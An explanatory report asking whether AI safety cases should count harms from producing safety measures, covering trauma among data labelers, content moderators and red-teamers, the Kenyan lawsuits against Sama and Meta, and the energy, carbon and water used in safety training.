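# Should safety cases count the harms incurred in producing the safety measures?

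## The question, and what a safety case is

Many AI chatbots include a filter, a smaller program that checks text for threats, abuse or sexual content and blocks it before a user reads it. A filter learns what to block from examples that people have to read and label. In November 2021 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began sending tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama, an outsourcing firm with a Nairobi office. About three dozen Sama employees read and sorted them, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Perrigo reported in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023) that OpenAI had confirmed their work went into a detector it later put into ChatGPT. All four employees Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally.

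A safety measure is anything a developer does to make a system safer. Process harm is harm caused by producing the measure, rather than by the finished system. One kind is distress among data labelers, who are paid to classify, rate or write examples. Training and testing also cause process harm through the energy and water they consume. Should a company or regulator take process harm into account when judging whether an AI system is safe, or whether it does more good than harm? High-hazard industries usually present the judgement that a system is safe in a document called a safety case, and AI developers and governments have begun to take an interest in these documents.

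### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The best-known definition comes from Defence Standard 00-56, which the British Ministry of Defence applies to its contractors. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the ministry's guidance for equipment projects, repeats this definition, which requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" and to show that the system is safe for its particular use and surroundings.

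*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) breaks a safety case into four parts and sketches each for a large language model.

- The objectives state what must be true for the system to be safe enough. In the sketch, the yearly chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths has to stay below one in ten million.
- The argument is a hierarchy of claims that together imply that the objectives hold, for instance that the model is not capable of serious damage even if it attempts it.
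- The evidence supports those claims. It includes test results and a report from outside red-teamers, people who try to make a model produce harmful output so that the developer can find the fault and fix it.
- The scope describes the system and the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who has access and which safeguards are running.

This sketch already includes human safety work. The system is described as trained on human feedback, and the red-teamers' report is used as evidence. Both are included for what they contribute to the claim of safety. The argument leaves out the work's effect on the people who did it, and could hardly include it when the objective is set at a thousand deaths.

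Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry. After a fire at Windscale in 1957, the government created a nuclear inspectorate, which at first had no authority over Windscale itself, according to NEI Magazine's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates the first safety cases to 1965 and describes them as part of a shift from compliance to goals. The regulator sets the goal, and the operator, who knows the plant best, has to show how it will meet it. According to guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the present duty to produce a safety case rests on conditions in site licences granted under the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, which consolidated earlier statutes. Risktec, a safety consultancy, says in *Regulatory reform* that safety cases became more widely used after the industrial accidents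 at Flixborough in 1974 and Seveso in 1976. British offshore oil production adopted them after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988.

Nearly all of these were accidents at working plants, which may explain why safety cases focus mainly on operation. The current edition of Defence Standard 00-56, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), has the same focus. Its purpose is to manage risk to life from equipment in service, and labeling is over before service begins. A labeler's trauma is therefore excluded, even though the standard's definition of "safe" covers psychological as well as physical injury, and the ministry's own employees as well as the public. Carbon and water are excluded because the standard covers environmental matters only where they create a risk to life.

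### How developers make a language model safer

Labeling usually comes first. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a moderation filter. The developers draw a large random sample of text from the company's products, mask personal details, and score every passage with the current version of the filter. They then choose some passages for labeling at random, some because the filter rates them as probably harmful, and some because the filter is most uncertain about them. Labelers read these and assign categories, auditors check a portion of the labels, and the developers retrain the filter and start again. In one experiment, the filter scored 500,000 passages in each of three rounds, and people labeled about 2,000 per round.

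About 40% of the passages selected this way belonged to at least one harmful category, compared with 3.4% of passages drawn at random. In a batch of 2,000, that is roughly 800 harmful passages instead of 68. The method saves a great deal of labor, since a random draw would need nearly twelve times as many passages to yield the same number of harmful ones. But labelers also spend far more of each working hour reading harmful text.

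Labeling uses computing for scoring and retraining, and models can also take over some of the human work. When Markov and colleagues had no suitable texts about self-harm, they used GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, to write some, though people still labeled the results. *Harmful YouTube Video Detection* (2024) goes further by comparing a later model, GPT-4-Turbo, with crowdworkers as a judge of harmful videos, and gives the strain on human annotators as one reason. It still used labels from trained people as the standard of comparison. Using models in these ways relieves people of part of the burden but requires more computing and electricity.

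Training on human ratings alters the language model itself. People converse with the model, or compare several of its answers, and rate what they read. A second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. Each stage takes computing, because the models have to generate and score many answers. Raters also have to read bad answers to mark them down. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) surveyed its raters' well-being for this reason, and noted that even a rater who skips a task may already have seen the harmful language in it.

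Red-teaming tests the result. In the OpenAI project, staff who probed the filter found that it gave high hate scores to text containing a hash sign, probably because many of the hateful examples in its training data were tweets. It also had trouble telling hatred of black people from dislike of black cats. The team wrote new examples and changed the training mix, so the testing led to more data work and computing. Red-teamers who test a chatbot try to make it produce disturbing material, and they read whatever it produces.

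The finished output filter uses computing power for every text it checks. Harm from that use belongs to the finished system, whereas harm from the labeling and training that produced the filter is process harm. The division is not always this clear. Markov and colleagues started their filter from a GPT model already trained on a large body of text, and they list lower brand risk for customers among the filter's uses, alongside safety. It is therefore unclear how much of the harm from the earlier training to attribute to the filter, and how much of the harm from producing the filter to attribute to safety. Dividing a harm among the several purposes of the activity that caused it is called allocation, and any attempt to quantify process harm faces this problem.

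### What it could mean to count process harm

Counting process harm could mean including it in the safety case itself. The claim of acceptable safety would then cover labelers and red-teamers as well as users, and a developer could not complete the case without showing that the risks to these workers were under control. Defence practice offers a partial precedent. Under ASEMS guidance, a safety case starts at the concept stage and must show that any current activity, including tests and trials, can go ahead safely. Before user trials, a report must show that risks to the ministry's personnel are under control. A red-teamer, who reads what the model produces, is in much the same position as a trials crew. The comparison is weaker for a labeler who reads text from the internet, because the system being assessed did not produce the hazard. Still, safety cases have expanded in scope before. Risktec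 notes that North Sea operators began to include environmental protection in theirs after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

Counting could also mean including process harm in a wider judgement of net benefit. The safety case would stay the same, and a company board or a regulator would separately weigh the harm the measure prevents against the harm it causes. A net test is a rule that approves the measure whenever it prevents more harm than it causes. Habli and colleagues already separate an ethics argument from the system safety argument, so this wider judgement would not need a new kind of safety case.

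Someone could also record process harm and limit it elsewhere, through employment law, purchasing contracts or environmental permits, without weighing it against the good the measure does. A separate limit caps the harm to a particular group whatever the total benefit, but it is worth little unless somebody checks that it is being followed. OpenAI believed it had something like this in Kenya. The company told Perrigo it had understood that Sama limited exposure to explicit content, offered one-to-one counseling and let workers opt out without penalty. The employees Perrigo interviewed described counseling as rare and unhelpful, while Sama said therapists were available at any time.

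The choice makes a practical difference. Suppose a filter works well, but making it left several labelers with lasting trauma that shorter shifts would have prevented. If the safety case covers labelers, the developer cannot truthfully claim that the risks to them were under control. If the test is net harm, the filter passes as long as it prevents enough harm to users to outweigh the harm to labelers. If a separate limit applies to labelers, the filter's safety case still succeeds, but the labeling contract has been breached.

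One can therefore accept one of these and reject another. An engineer may want the safety case to cover only whether the system will hurt people in use, and may fear that a longer document will be a worse one. The fear has some basis. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases can become mere paperwork, a danger exposed by the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft. The same engineer can consistently advise a government about to make filters compulsory to include the labelers' injuries in its cost-benefit analysis. A trade union might object to that analysis because, with enough users, the benefit will outweigh almost any injury to a few dozen workers, and might demand a cap instead. And someone who wants labelers included in the safety case may doubt that trauma, carbon and averted abuse can be measured on one scale.

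### The question in print

Safety researchers have raised this question, mostly about whole AI systems. In *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) extend the safety case into an argument about ethical acceptability, and end by asking "how far upstream should we go?" Their examples are the miners who dig the minerals, the workers in semiconductor factories and the people who label images pixel by pixel. In engineering terms, they are asking where to draw the system boundary, which determines the activities and effects an assessment includes. They leave the question open, but warn that a narrow scope, though it keeps the work manageable, can turn into "wilful myopia".

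Porter and colleagues hold more firmly that the use of a system cannot be ethically acceptable if its design and development were unethical. They give little argument for this demanding principle. Taken literally, it would rule out a system if one team of labelers had been mistreated, no matter how much the system later helped its users.

Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Safety Paradox* that the safe adoption of AI depends on safe creation and ongoing use as well as safe deployment. They wrote this literature review for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that supports engineering research. In one of their examples, a camera system protects workers in a dangerous workplace but may exist only because badly paid workers somewhere else labeled its images, so the people who benefit are not the people who suffer. They also doubt that ordinary cost–benefit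 methods can compare a quick, measurable gain in safety with a slow decline in mental health. They call for "end-to-end" assurance across the whole supply chain, which comes closest to putting process harm in the safety case.

The review draws on 333 sources, but its thesis is a premise, not a finding. Coldicutt and colleagues call it their contention and chose the range of material to suit it. Their sources can show that people upstream are harmed, but that evidence alone does not settle whether a safety case is the right place to count the harm.

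A safety measure exists mainly to reduce harm, so any harm done in making it must be subtracted from the benefit that justifies it. An AI system as a whole, by contrast, may offer convenience, income or knowledge in return for the harm done in producing it.

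## Harm to the people who label data and test models

Some labelers and red-teamers say the disturbing material they work with has made them ill, but clinicians have examined few of them. Evidence about these workers comes mainly from interviews and lawsuits. Most of the medical evidence concerns content moderators, who review posts for social media companies such as Meta and decide what to remove. A clinician's diagnosis is stronger evidence than a high score on a symptom questionnaire, and an untested allegation in a court filing is weaker than either.

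### How the work can cause illness

A person can develop post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) without having been in danger. DSM-5, the diagnostic manual of American psychiatry, lists repeated exposure to the details of traumatic events as a possible cause, including exposure through a screen if it is part of a job. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) explains the effect through social fear learning. People learn what to fear partly by watching others get hurt, which can usefully teach them to avoid a dangerous road junction. The same process can leave a moderator with intrusive memories, which are unwanted images or thoughts that return outside work. Only a small minority of people who go through a potentially traumatic event develop PTSD, and watching harm generally does less lasting damage than facing it. But a moderator may review hundreds or thousands of items in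 a day, far more than a journalist or an emergency dispatcher would encounter.

Employees who labeled text for OpenAI's filter told Perrigo that they read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. Sama put the number at 70. The employees said some passages ran to more than 1,000 words. Skimming would not spare labelers much, because the right category can depend on a detail, such as the age of a person in a sexual scene. Perrigo reported take-home pay of $1.32 to $2 an hour, while Sama said workers could earn up to $3.74.

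Low pay can make a harmful job harder to leave, though it does not itself cause PTSD. Muthoni (2026), in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, describes a Kenyan moderator who says he watched five bound men being killed on his first day and stayed because he had only just found the job. Moderators from other African countries had a further reason to stay, since many of them lost their work permits along with their jobs.

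Secrecy may add to the damage by cutting workers off from people they could talk to. Gauthier and colleagues found that moderators outside the United States who had told fewer people about their work had worse symptoms of PTSD and depression. The symptoms could have caused the silence, because people who are unwell often withdraw, and the link did not appear in a smaller American sample. Still, an employer that forbids its workers to discuss their work risks their health and makes the harm harder for outsiders to find.

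### The Kenyan lawsuits

Sama stopped working for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months before the contracts were due to end, according to Perrigo. The best-known lawsuits concern another Sama contract, under which employees in Nairobi moderated Facebook. The first of these Kenyan cases dates from May 2022, according to Nothias, a New York University researcher who summarized them in March 2026. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator from South Africa, sued Sama and Meta over irregular pay, union busting and inadequate mental health support. He had been diagnosed with PTSD and severe depression, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a group that tracks complaints against companies. According to the filings, Sama's job advertisements used terms such as "call centre agents" and did not warn of disturbing content.

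In January 2023 Meta decided to close the Nairobi operation, cutting more than 200 jobs. That March, 183 moderators sued for unfair dismissal. They also alleged that Meta had told Majorel, the next contractor, not to hire them. A judge made an interim order in June. *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023), by Foxglove, a British non-profit that supports the moderators, presents the order as the first of its kind. The judge held that Meta was the moderators' true employer, in part because they used Facebook's own software, and told the company to provide medical, psychiatric and psychological care.

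Meta and the moderators then tried mediation, which had failed by October, according to Hellerstein's *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (2023). In December the court declined to hold Meta in contempt. Meta had argued all along that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it, but lost that argument on appeal in September 2024. By then, about 185 moderators were seeking $1.6 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*.

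*Ex-Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Meta Over PTSD from Graphic Content* reports that the moderators' lawyers have given the court diagnoses of PTSD, anxiety and depression for more than 140 people, 81% of whom had severe PTSD symptoms. At least 40 were misusing alcohol, drugs or medication such as sleeping pills, according to The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean*, and some said their marriages had broken down.

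The diagnoses are better evidence than a questionnaire, but one side in a lawsuit obtained them and is using them to seek compensation. People who sue are also likely to be sicker than their colleagues, though that bias may be smaller than usual here. If not many more than 200 people lost their jobs in the closure, the 183 who sued were most of the workforce, and the rate of illness in the whole group must have been high even if nobody else was ill. We cannot tell from the diagnoses how many would have been ill anyway, because some moderators had come from countries at war and all of them had just lost their jobs.

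Sama has said it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support, according to the Associated Press (2026). Meta said it requires contractors to pay above the local industry standard and to provide trained practitioners on site.

The court postponed a ruling in February 2026. Ground News' *Kenya* (2026), a short notice from 27 April, reports that the court has since ruled in favor of 187 former moderators over alleged violations of labor rights. The notice mentions neither damages nor any finding about the cause of the illnesses. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November the Oversight Lab, an African technology accountability group, was still calling for compensation and tighter rules on outsourcing. In the United States, Facebook paid $52 million in 2020 to settle a similar claim and fund treatment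 for moderators, according to the NZ Herald, though a settlement also leaves the question of cause open.

In May 2023, moderators who had handled material for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, also formed a union in Nairobi. A Kenyan court has since confirmed that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements, Omelo and Nyarianya reported in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*. A union could bargain over shift lengths and counseling before anyone falls ill, which a lawsuit cannot do. But its bargaining power is uncertain when the client can end the contract. In April 2026, Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after losing its work for Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

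In a newer case that is closer to AI labeling, thirty former Sama workers sued in 2026 for 3.6 billion shillings (roughly $28 million) over work that included training Meta's AI on video from its camera-equipped glasses. One worker says that every item on his first day was sexual, that his job description didn't include this, and that he was given a secrecy agreement to sign when he protested. He also describes sexual and violent material involving children, and live scenes of bombing and strangling. Documents in the case show a seven-hour schedule with 46 minutes of breaks and 28 minutes for well-being. From January 2026, the working day grew to almost eight and a half hours and breaks shrank to 30 minutes. An exit form barred workers from discussing the job for five years.

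All of this is allegation except the documents. The denials Muthoni reports from Meta and Sama respond to the moderators' older case. The account of the new claim includes no diagnoses.

### What clinicians have measured

Gauthier and colleagues carried out the most thorough clinical study so far, in two parts. They first surveyed 166 moderators reached through contractors linked to a large technology company, mainly in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The moderators were 28 on average and spent about three hours a day on potentially distressing content. Two thirds had reviewed material showing the physical or sexual abuse of children. Nearly four in five earned $30,000 a year or less.

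For the second part, the team recruited 45 people around Seattle. Nineteen were moderators, who spent nearly five hours a day on distressing content, and more than half of them earned at least $90,000. The other 26 worked in data labeling or technical support and did not expect to see anything disturbing. Everyone filled in the same questionnaires as the international group. Clinical trainees also conducted diagnostic interviews with them at the start and three months later, and licensed psychologists reviewed the trainees' ratings each week.

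| Share of each group with the condition | International moderators (166) | US moderators (19) | US labelers and support staff (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Current PTSD, by interview | not assessed | 5.3% | 0% |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | not assessed | 15.8% | 0% |
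| Major depression in the past, by interview | not assessed | 57.9% | 26.9% |
| Marked physical symptoms such as headaches, by questionnaire | 68.7% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| Hazardous drinking, by questionnaire | 18.3% | 10.5% | 38.5% |

The questionnaires suggest that a quarter of moderators have PTSD and nearly half have depression. Gauthier and colleagues note that general population surveys find at most 8.4% of people have PTSD over a year, and at most 10.4% have depression. But the labelers and support staff in Seattle also had rates well above those levels, though their work didn't expose them to disturbing content. The American moderators' rates of both conditions were about 11 percentage points higher than theirs, a difference too small to be statistically significant in groups of this size. That difference is a better estimate of what moderation adds than the full rates of 26% for PTSD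 and 42% for depression.

Five of the 19 American moderators scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for PTSD, but the interviewers diagnosed current PTSD in only one. This may be partly because the questionnaire picks up symptoms from any trauma in a person's life, whereas the interviewers asked specifically about the job. One case in 19 is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about a quarter. Anyone estimating the harm therefore has to choose between a large sample with a crude measure and a careful measure on very few people.

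Gauthier and colleagues also report that moderators were eight times as likely as the comparison group to have a current mood disorder, but that ratio is based on three moderators and nobody in the comparison group. An exact test, which suits such small counts better than the test in the paper, gives a probability of about 7% that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven, above the usual 5% threshold. The difference in past depression, 11 of 19 moderators against seven of 26 people in the comparison group, rests on more cases, but some of those episodes may have come before the job.

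The largest gap in the paper, in the severity of PTSD symptoms, needs similar care. On a scale that runs to 80, interviewers rated the moderators at around 5 on average, which is below the clinical range, and the comparison group at 0.04. However, they rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying traumatic exposure, and just one person in the comparison group had one. If that person scored 1 and the other 25 counted as zero, the group's average would be 0.04. The gap is therefore weak evidence of how the two groups would have compared if interviewers had rated everyone.

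At the start, the two groups reported similar numbers of work-related intrusive memories. Three months later, the moderators reported more, about 11 in two weeks, but the groups no longer differed in depression or mood disorders.

In both samples, moderators with frequent negative thoughts about themselves and the world were worst off, followed by those under more general stress and those who coped by avoidance. Moderators who thought their employer cared little about wellness were more depressed. The number of hours a day spent on distressing content made no clear difference. But most moderators reported four hours or less, probably because employers had set limits, so the study could not show the effect of eight hours. Earlier surveys by Spence and colleagues did find more distress among moderators with more exposure.

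Gauthier and colleagues say their findings do not show that moderation causes mental illness. They had no measurements from before people started the job, and people with existing problems may be more likely to take it or to have no alternative. Some of the data comes from later in the COVID-19 pandemic, when many of these workers were at home. Customer support is also stressful, which may have narrowed the gap between the Seattle groups. The study included only people still in the job, so it would have missed anyone too ill to continue. Microsoft paid for the research but had no part in its design or analysis.

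Other surveys vary so much that a single rate would be misleading. Gauthier and colleagues cite one by Spence and colleagues in which 53% of 167 moderators had a clinical level of distress. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites another by Spence's group in which 93.1% of 188 moderators had moderate to severe distress. Different thresholds might explain some of the difference, and neither figure is a rate of diagnosed illness.

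### From moderators to labelers

The labelers in Seattle handled ordinary content, so their results don't show how labeling abuse for a living affects people. Nobody appears to have done a comparable clinical study of labelers like those at Sama, so moderators are the nearest substitute for now.

Content moderators and filter labelers do similar work. Both look at an item, categorize it and go on to the next, often for a contractor and under a secrecy agreement. Both see a high concentration of material likely to be harmful, since users or software have already flagged most of what reaches a moderator, and filter teams deliberately pick out such passages for labeling. If repeated exposure to the details of traumatic events causes the harm, it should not matter whether the worker's decision removes a post or trains a model.

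There are also reasons to expect labeling text to do less harm than moderating content. Moderators whom Spence and colleagues interviewed found videos much worse with the sound on, and some shrank images to make them bearable, which suggests that vividness matters. Labeling projects can also be short. Sama's work for OpenAI lasted a few months, while some of the Kenyan moderators worked for Meta from 2019 to 2023. On the other hand, labelers rarely find out what their labels achieved, whereas moderators sometimes learn that they have helped to rescue a child, which they describe as one of the few rewards of the job.

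The moderators' results therefore show what could happen to labelers who read violent or sexual material for months with poor support. They don't give a rate for labelers in general, so it would be wrong to multiply 26% by the number of people in the industry.

It would also be wrong to attribute all of labelers' distress to safety work, because much labeling serves to make a model more useful, for instance by teaching it to recognize objects or give fuller answers. A fair test is whether the developer would have ordered the same work if it had cared only about usefulness. OpenAI would have had little reason to send Sama descriptions of child abuse except to build a filter, so almost all the harm from that project is process harm. By contrast, the workers who labeled video from Meta's glasses had a training manual that called for answers helpful to a user, which suggests they were working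 on an assistant for everyday use. If their allegations are true, they were harmed mostly for the sake of the product.

Facebook moderation falls outside both categories because its purpose is to protect the users of a social network. It is relevant here only as evidence of what such work does to people. Some tasks fall into both categories. A rater who compares two answers may be judging both which is more helpful and which is less dangerous, so a record of hours can't show how much time went to each.

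### How red-teaming differs

Unlike labelers, who are given disturbing material, red-teamers have to help create it. To find out whether a chatbot will write racist propaganda, a tester may take on the views and coded language of a white supremacist and coax the model into answering. The tester then judges how harmful the answer is, writes a report and starts again. Pendse and colleagues call this interactional labor and argue that it has its own risks.

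Pendse and colleagues' main idea is moral injury, the guilt and shame that can follow when people act against their own deeply held beliefs. They cite studies in which American veterans who had killed had more symptoms of PTSD than those who had not, even after researchers allowed for how much violence each had seen. Slaughterhouse workers also have high rates of depression and intrusive thoughts. To answer the objection that red-teamers know they are hurting nobody, Pendse and colleagues cite an experiment in which Slater and colleagues asked volunteers to give electric shocks to a virtual woman whenever she made a mistake in a memory test. The volunteers knew she was not real, yet their bodies showed signs of stress. The reaction was weaker, but still present, when she communicated only by text.

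The experiment supports the modest claim that pretending to do harm can be stressful. It measured stress during a short session, so it could not show lasting illness. The comparison with veterans is much looser, because killing a person and typing a cruel prompt have almost nothing in common except that both are actions.

Red-teamers interviewed by Zhang and colleagues, whose work Pendse and colleagues draw on, described poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness to threats. Some felt worse about themselves as they got better at the task. This is understandable, since a successful attack proves that the tester could imagine it. Actors report similar effects after playing disturbing roles for a long time, and a few say they began to mistake a character's thoughts for their own.

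Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked its red-teamers about their well-being and found that they felt positive about the work. But testers who choose their topics and work for a few hours may have little in common with contractors who spend months working with content about child abuse. *When Testing AI Tests Us* is a position paper with no new measurements, and no study has yet established how many red-teamers become ill. The case for protecting them currently rests on a plausible mechanism and credible personal accounts. This evidence justifies cheap precautions but would not support a figure in a cost-benefit analysis.

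### Protective measures

Employers have many possible protections but little evidence about which ones work. Gauthier and colleagues call for trials of changes to workload and to how software displays disturbing material.

Blurring and similar effects are among the few measures that researchers have tested on real reviewers. In 2019 a Google team tested two of them in a live review operation. Turning images gray reduced the emotional effect on reviewers, but they found fully blurred images hard to work with. Moderators have also devised their own measures, such as muting a video. These measures do little for people who label text, because they have to read the words that cause the harm.

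Limits on daily exposure are common and plausibly help. Whether they reduce the total harm depends on how harm grows with exposure. Suppose a project needs 12 hours of reading a day. Three people could do four hours each, or six people could do two. If harm rises in proportion to hours, the total is the same and the limit only spreads it over more people. If harm grows with the square of the hours, the total falls by half, from 48 units to 24. The limit would help even more if people recovered overnight from exposure below some threshold. Research has not yet established which of these is right, so some employers' limits may be preventing a great deal of illness while others may only be spreading it across more workers.

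The same uncertainty applies to rotation, in which workers temporarily move to other tasks. Gauthier and colleagues suggest breaks of weeks or months. Pendse and colleagues recommend giving red-teamers a variety of projects, an idea from research on burnout among social workers. Neither team reports a trial with labelers or red-teamers.

Counseling has a mixed record. In a survey by Spence and colleagues, moderators were less distressed if mental health services were available and if they talked to colleagues, but those who used the services were no better off than those who did not. Counseling may still have helped, since people in distress are more likely to seek it. Some moderators worried that a counselor would report back to their employer, and others did not want to expose the counselor to what they had seen. An independent service with staff who know the work might address both concerns,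 as might paid peer support from former moderators, which Pendse and colleagues propose.

For red-teamers, they also suggest two habits from the theater. Actors debrief by talking through a role with others afterwards, and "de-role" with a routine that marks the return to ordinary life. A red-teamer could use a separate computer profile for attacks and close it at the end of the session. This takes almost no effort, but nobody has tested it on red-teamers.

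The most radical way to protect raters is to have a model do the rating. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, published in 2022, used a model to judge which of two answers was less harmful, based on a set of written principles. People still rated answers for helpfulness. In later comparisons, crowdworkers judged the resulting chatbot less harmful than one trained on human ratings of harm, so the switch did not make the safety measure worse. The process still involved people in other ways. The training used thousands of harmful prompts that human red-teamers had written for earlier research, and crowdworkers had to read the chatbots' answers to compare them.

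This reduces total exposure, because one batch of human work can serve many rounds of training. Some other measures only move the exposure to someone else. When Sama gave up moderation, Meta passed the job to Majorel, and different people watched the videos. A developer that drops a contractor after bad publicity may improve its reputation while the new workers have less experience and no better support. Letting individual labelers opt out has the same weakness if colleagues must take the passages they refuse, although it does let the most vulnerable avoid those passages.

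Automation could also concentrate the harm. Pendse and colleagues warn that as models take over routine red-teaming, people may be left with the cases that models handle badly, which are likely to be stranger and more disturbing. Fewer people would then do the work, but each might face a higher risk than red-teamers do today.

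## Energy, carbon and water used in safety work

Automating safety work moves part of its burden from people to computers. Several developers have published the energy, carbon and water footprints of their models, but they don't report safety work separately. Anyone who wants that figure has to estimate it from other published numbers.

### How to measure a footprint

The calculation starts with the electricity the chips draw. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured it while the Allen Institute for AI, in the United States, developed its Olmo 3 language models. They logged the power drawn by the graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing, more than once a second. They multiplied the result by 1.74 to cover the other server equipment and by 1.2 to cover cooling and other building overheads.

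The emissions are this electricity multiplied by the carbon intensity of the local grid, which is the carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour (kWh). The water use is the electricity multiplied by the water consumed per kWh at the data center and the power stations. The last step adds a share of the harm from manufacturing the chips, spread over an assumed life of four years.

A GPU that draws 600 watts for an hour uses 0.6 kWh itself and about 1.25 kWh with overheads. On the Texas grid that supplied Olmo 3, generating this electricity emits 0.42 kg of carbon dioxide and consumes 1.6 liters of water. Manufacturing adds only 0.013 kg of carbon dioxide, but this figure is the least reliable. Chip makers do not publish their manufacturing emissions, so *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) uses a figure from a study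 of an older model.

### The published accounts

Olmo 3 has the most detailed account of the resources used to create a model. The French developer Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) presents a life cycle analysis of its model Mistral Large 2. Carbone 4, the consultancy that carried out the analysis, says it covers every phase from making the hardware to answering users. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the electricity that Google's Gemini assistant uses to answer a text prompt. The carbon figures below include other greenhouse gases, converted to the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide.

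| Account | What it includes | Energy | Carbon | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, all development | Experiments, failed runs, final training, data generation, hardware | 12.3 million kWh | 4,251 tonnes | 15.9 million liters |
| Mistral Large 2, total | Training, 18 months of use, hardware | not given | 20,400 tonnes | 281 million liters |
| Mistral's assistant, one reply of 400 tokens (about 300 words) | Use and hardware, but not the user's device | not given | 1.14 g | 45 mL |
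| Gemini, median text prompt | Use, idle machines and hardware, but not training, outside networks or the user's device | 0.24 watt-hours | 0.03 g | 0.26 mL |

Experiments and failed runs took 82% of the GPU hours used to develop Olmo 3, so counting only the final training runs would have understated its footprint about fivefold. The same seems to hold at larger companies. Morrison, Smith and Strubell cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, that final runs account for 10–23% of research and development computing spending at three of them. A full account of safety training would therefore need to include failed attempts.

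Morrison, Smith and Strubell also report that Olmo 3 emitted about eight times as much carbon as the institute's earlier models. Part of that difference arises because the 2025 account of the earlier models left out server equipment other than GPUs. Applying the same 1.74 multiplier to those models reduces the ratio to about five.

Different accounting methods also explain much of the gap between Mistral's 1.14 g and Google's 0.03 g. Google counts the clean electricity it buys, which lowers its carbon intensity from 345 to 94 g per kWh, while Mistral used the intensity of the local grid. If Google did the same, a Gemini prompt would emit about 0.09 g, and Mistral's reply would still emit about 12 times as much. Reply length, hardware and model efficiency could explain the rest, but neither company has published enough to separate their effects.

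The water figures are even harder to compare. Google counted the water used to cool its data centers but not the water consumed by power stations. Morrison and colleagues assumed that the closed-loop cooling in Olmo 3's data center consumed no water, so nearly all of the 15.9 million liters they reported was consumed at power stations. Using Google's method, they would have reported almost no water use.

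Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours is also for the median prompt. A small number of very long prompts can use a large share of the energy without moving the median, so multiplying the figure by the number of prompts would probably understate Gemini's total energy use.

These figures go out of date quickly. Elsworth and colleagues found that the energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Meanwhile, people have begun giving models much longer tasks. Fowler, Almatov and Fein (2026), in *Vals Environmental Impacts Report*, estimated the energy that 16 models needed for a set of 2,157 tasks in fields such as law, finance and coding. The averages ranged from about 11 watt-hours per task to more than 800, as much energy as about 46 to 3,500 Gemini prompts. They calculated these figures from the length of the models' output and the models' published designs, using software called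 EcoLogits. The software may overestimate energy use, since Elsworth and colleagues report that it gives 1.8 to 7 watt-hours even for a short chat reply.

Fowler and colleagues could not cover models whose designs are secret, which include the leading commercial ones. In September 2026, the Sustainable AI Group launched a method for estimating these models' energy use, which its *CLEER Dashboard* applies. It matches each closed model to open models of similar performance and uses their measured energy. The dashboard's default setting assumes electricity from on-site gas generators, at a carbon intensity of 640 g per kWh, nearly seven times the figure Google used. A carbon figure from the dashboard therefore means little if quoted without the setting behind it.

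### Training and testing

Developers do most safety training after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Olmo 3's later stages took about 1.8 million of its 8.3 million GPU hours, or 21%, excluding the computing used to generate training data. That share is close to an upper limit for the project's safety training, unless the team also did substantial safety work earlier, such as filtering the pretraining text.

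The real share used for safety must be much lower. Most of the later computing went to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and training favors the ones that score well. For Olmo 3, this training used tasks with checkable answers and improved reasoning and instruction following. The larger reasoning model's separate later training used 17 times as much energy as that of the version that answers without long reasoning. As developers do more of this training, the share of computing after pretraining becomes a worse guide to the share used for safety.

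If a tenth of the later computing served safety, safety training would account for 2.1% of Olmo 3's GPU hours, or roughly 220,000 kWh and 70 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The true energy use would be somewhat lower even then, because some chips in reinforcement learning sit idle about three quarters of the time. The tenth is a guess, and replacing it would require a rule for splitting that computing between safety and usefulness.

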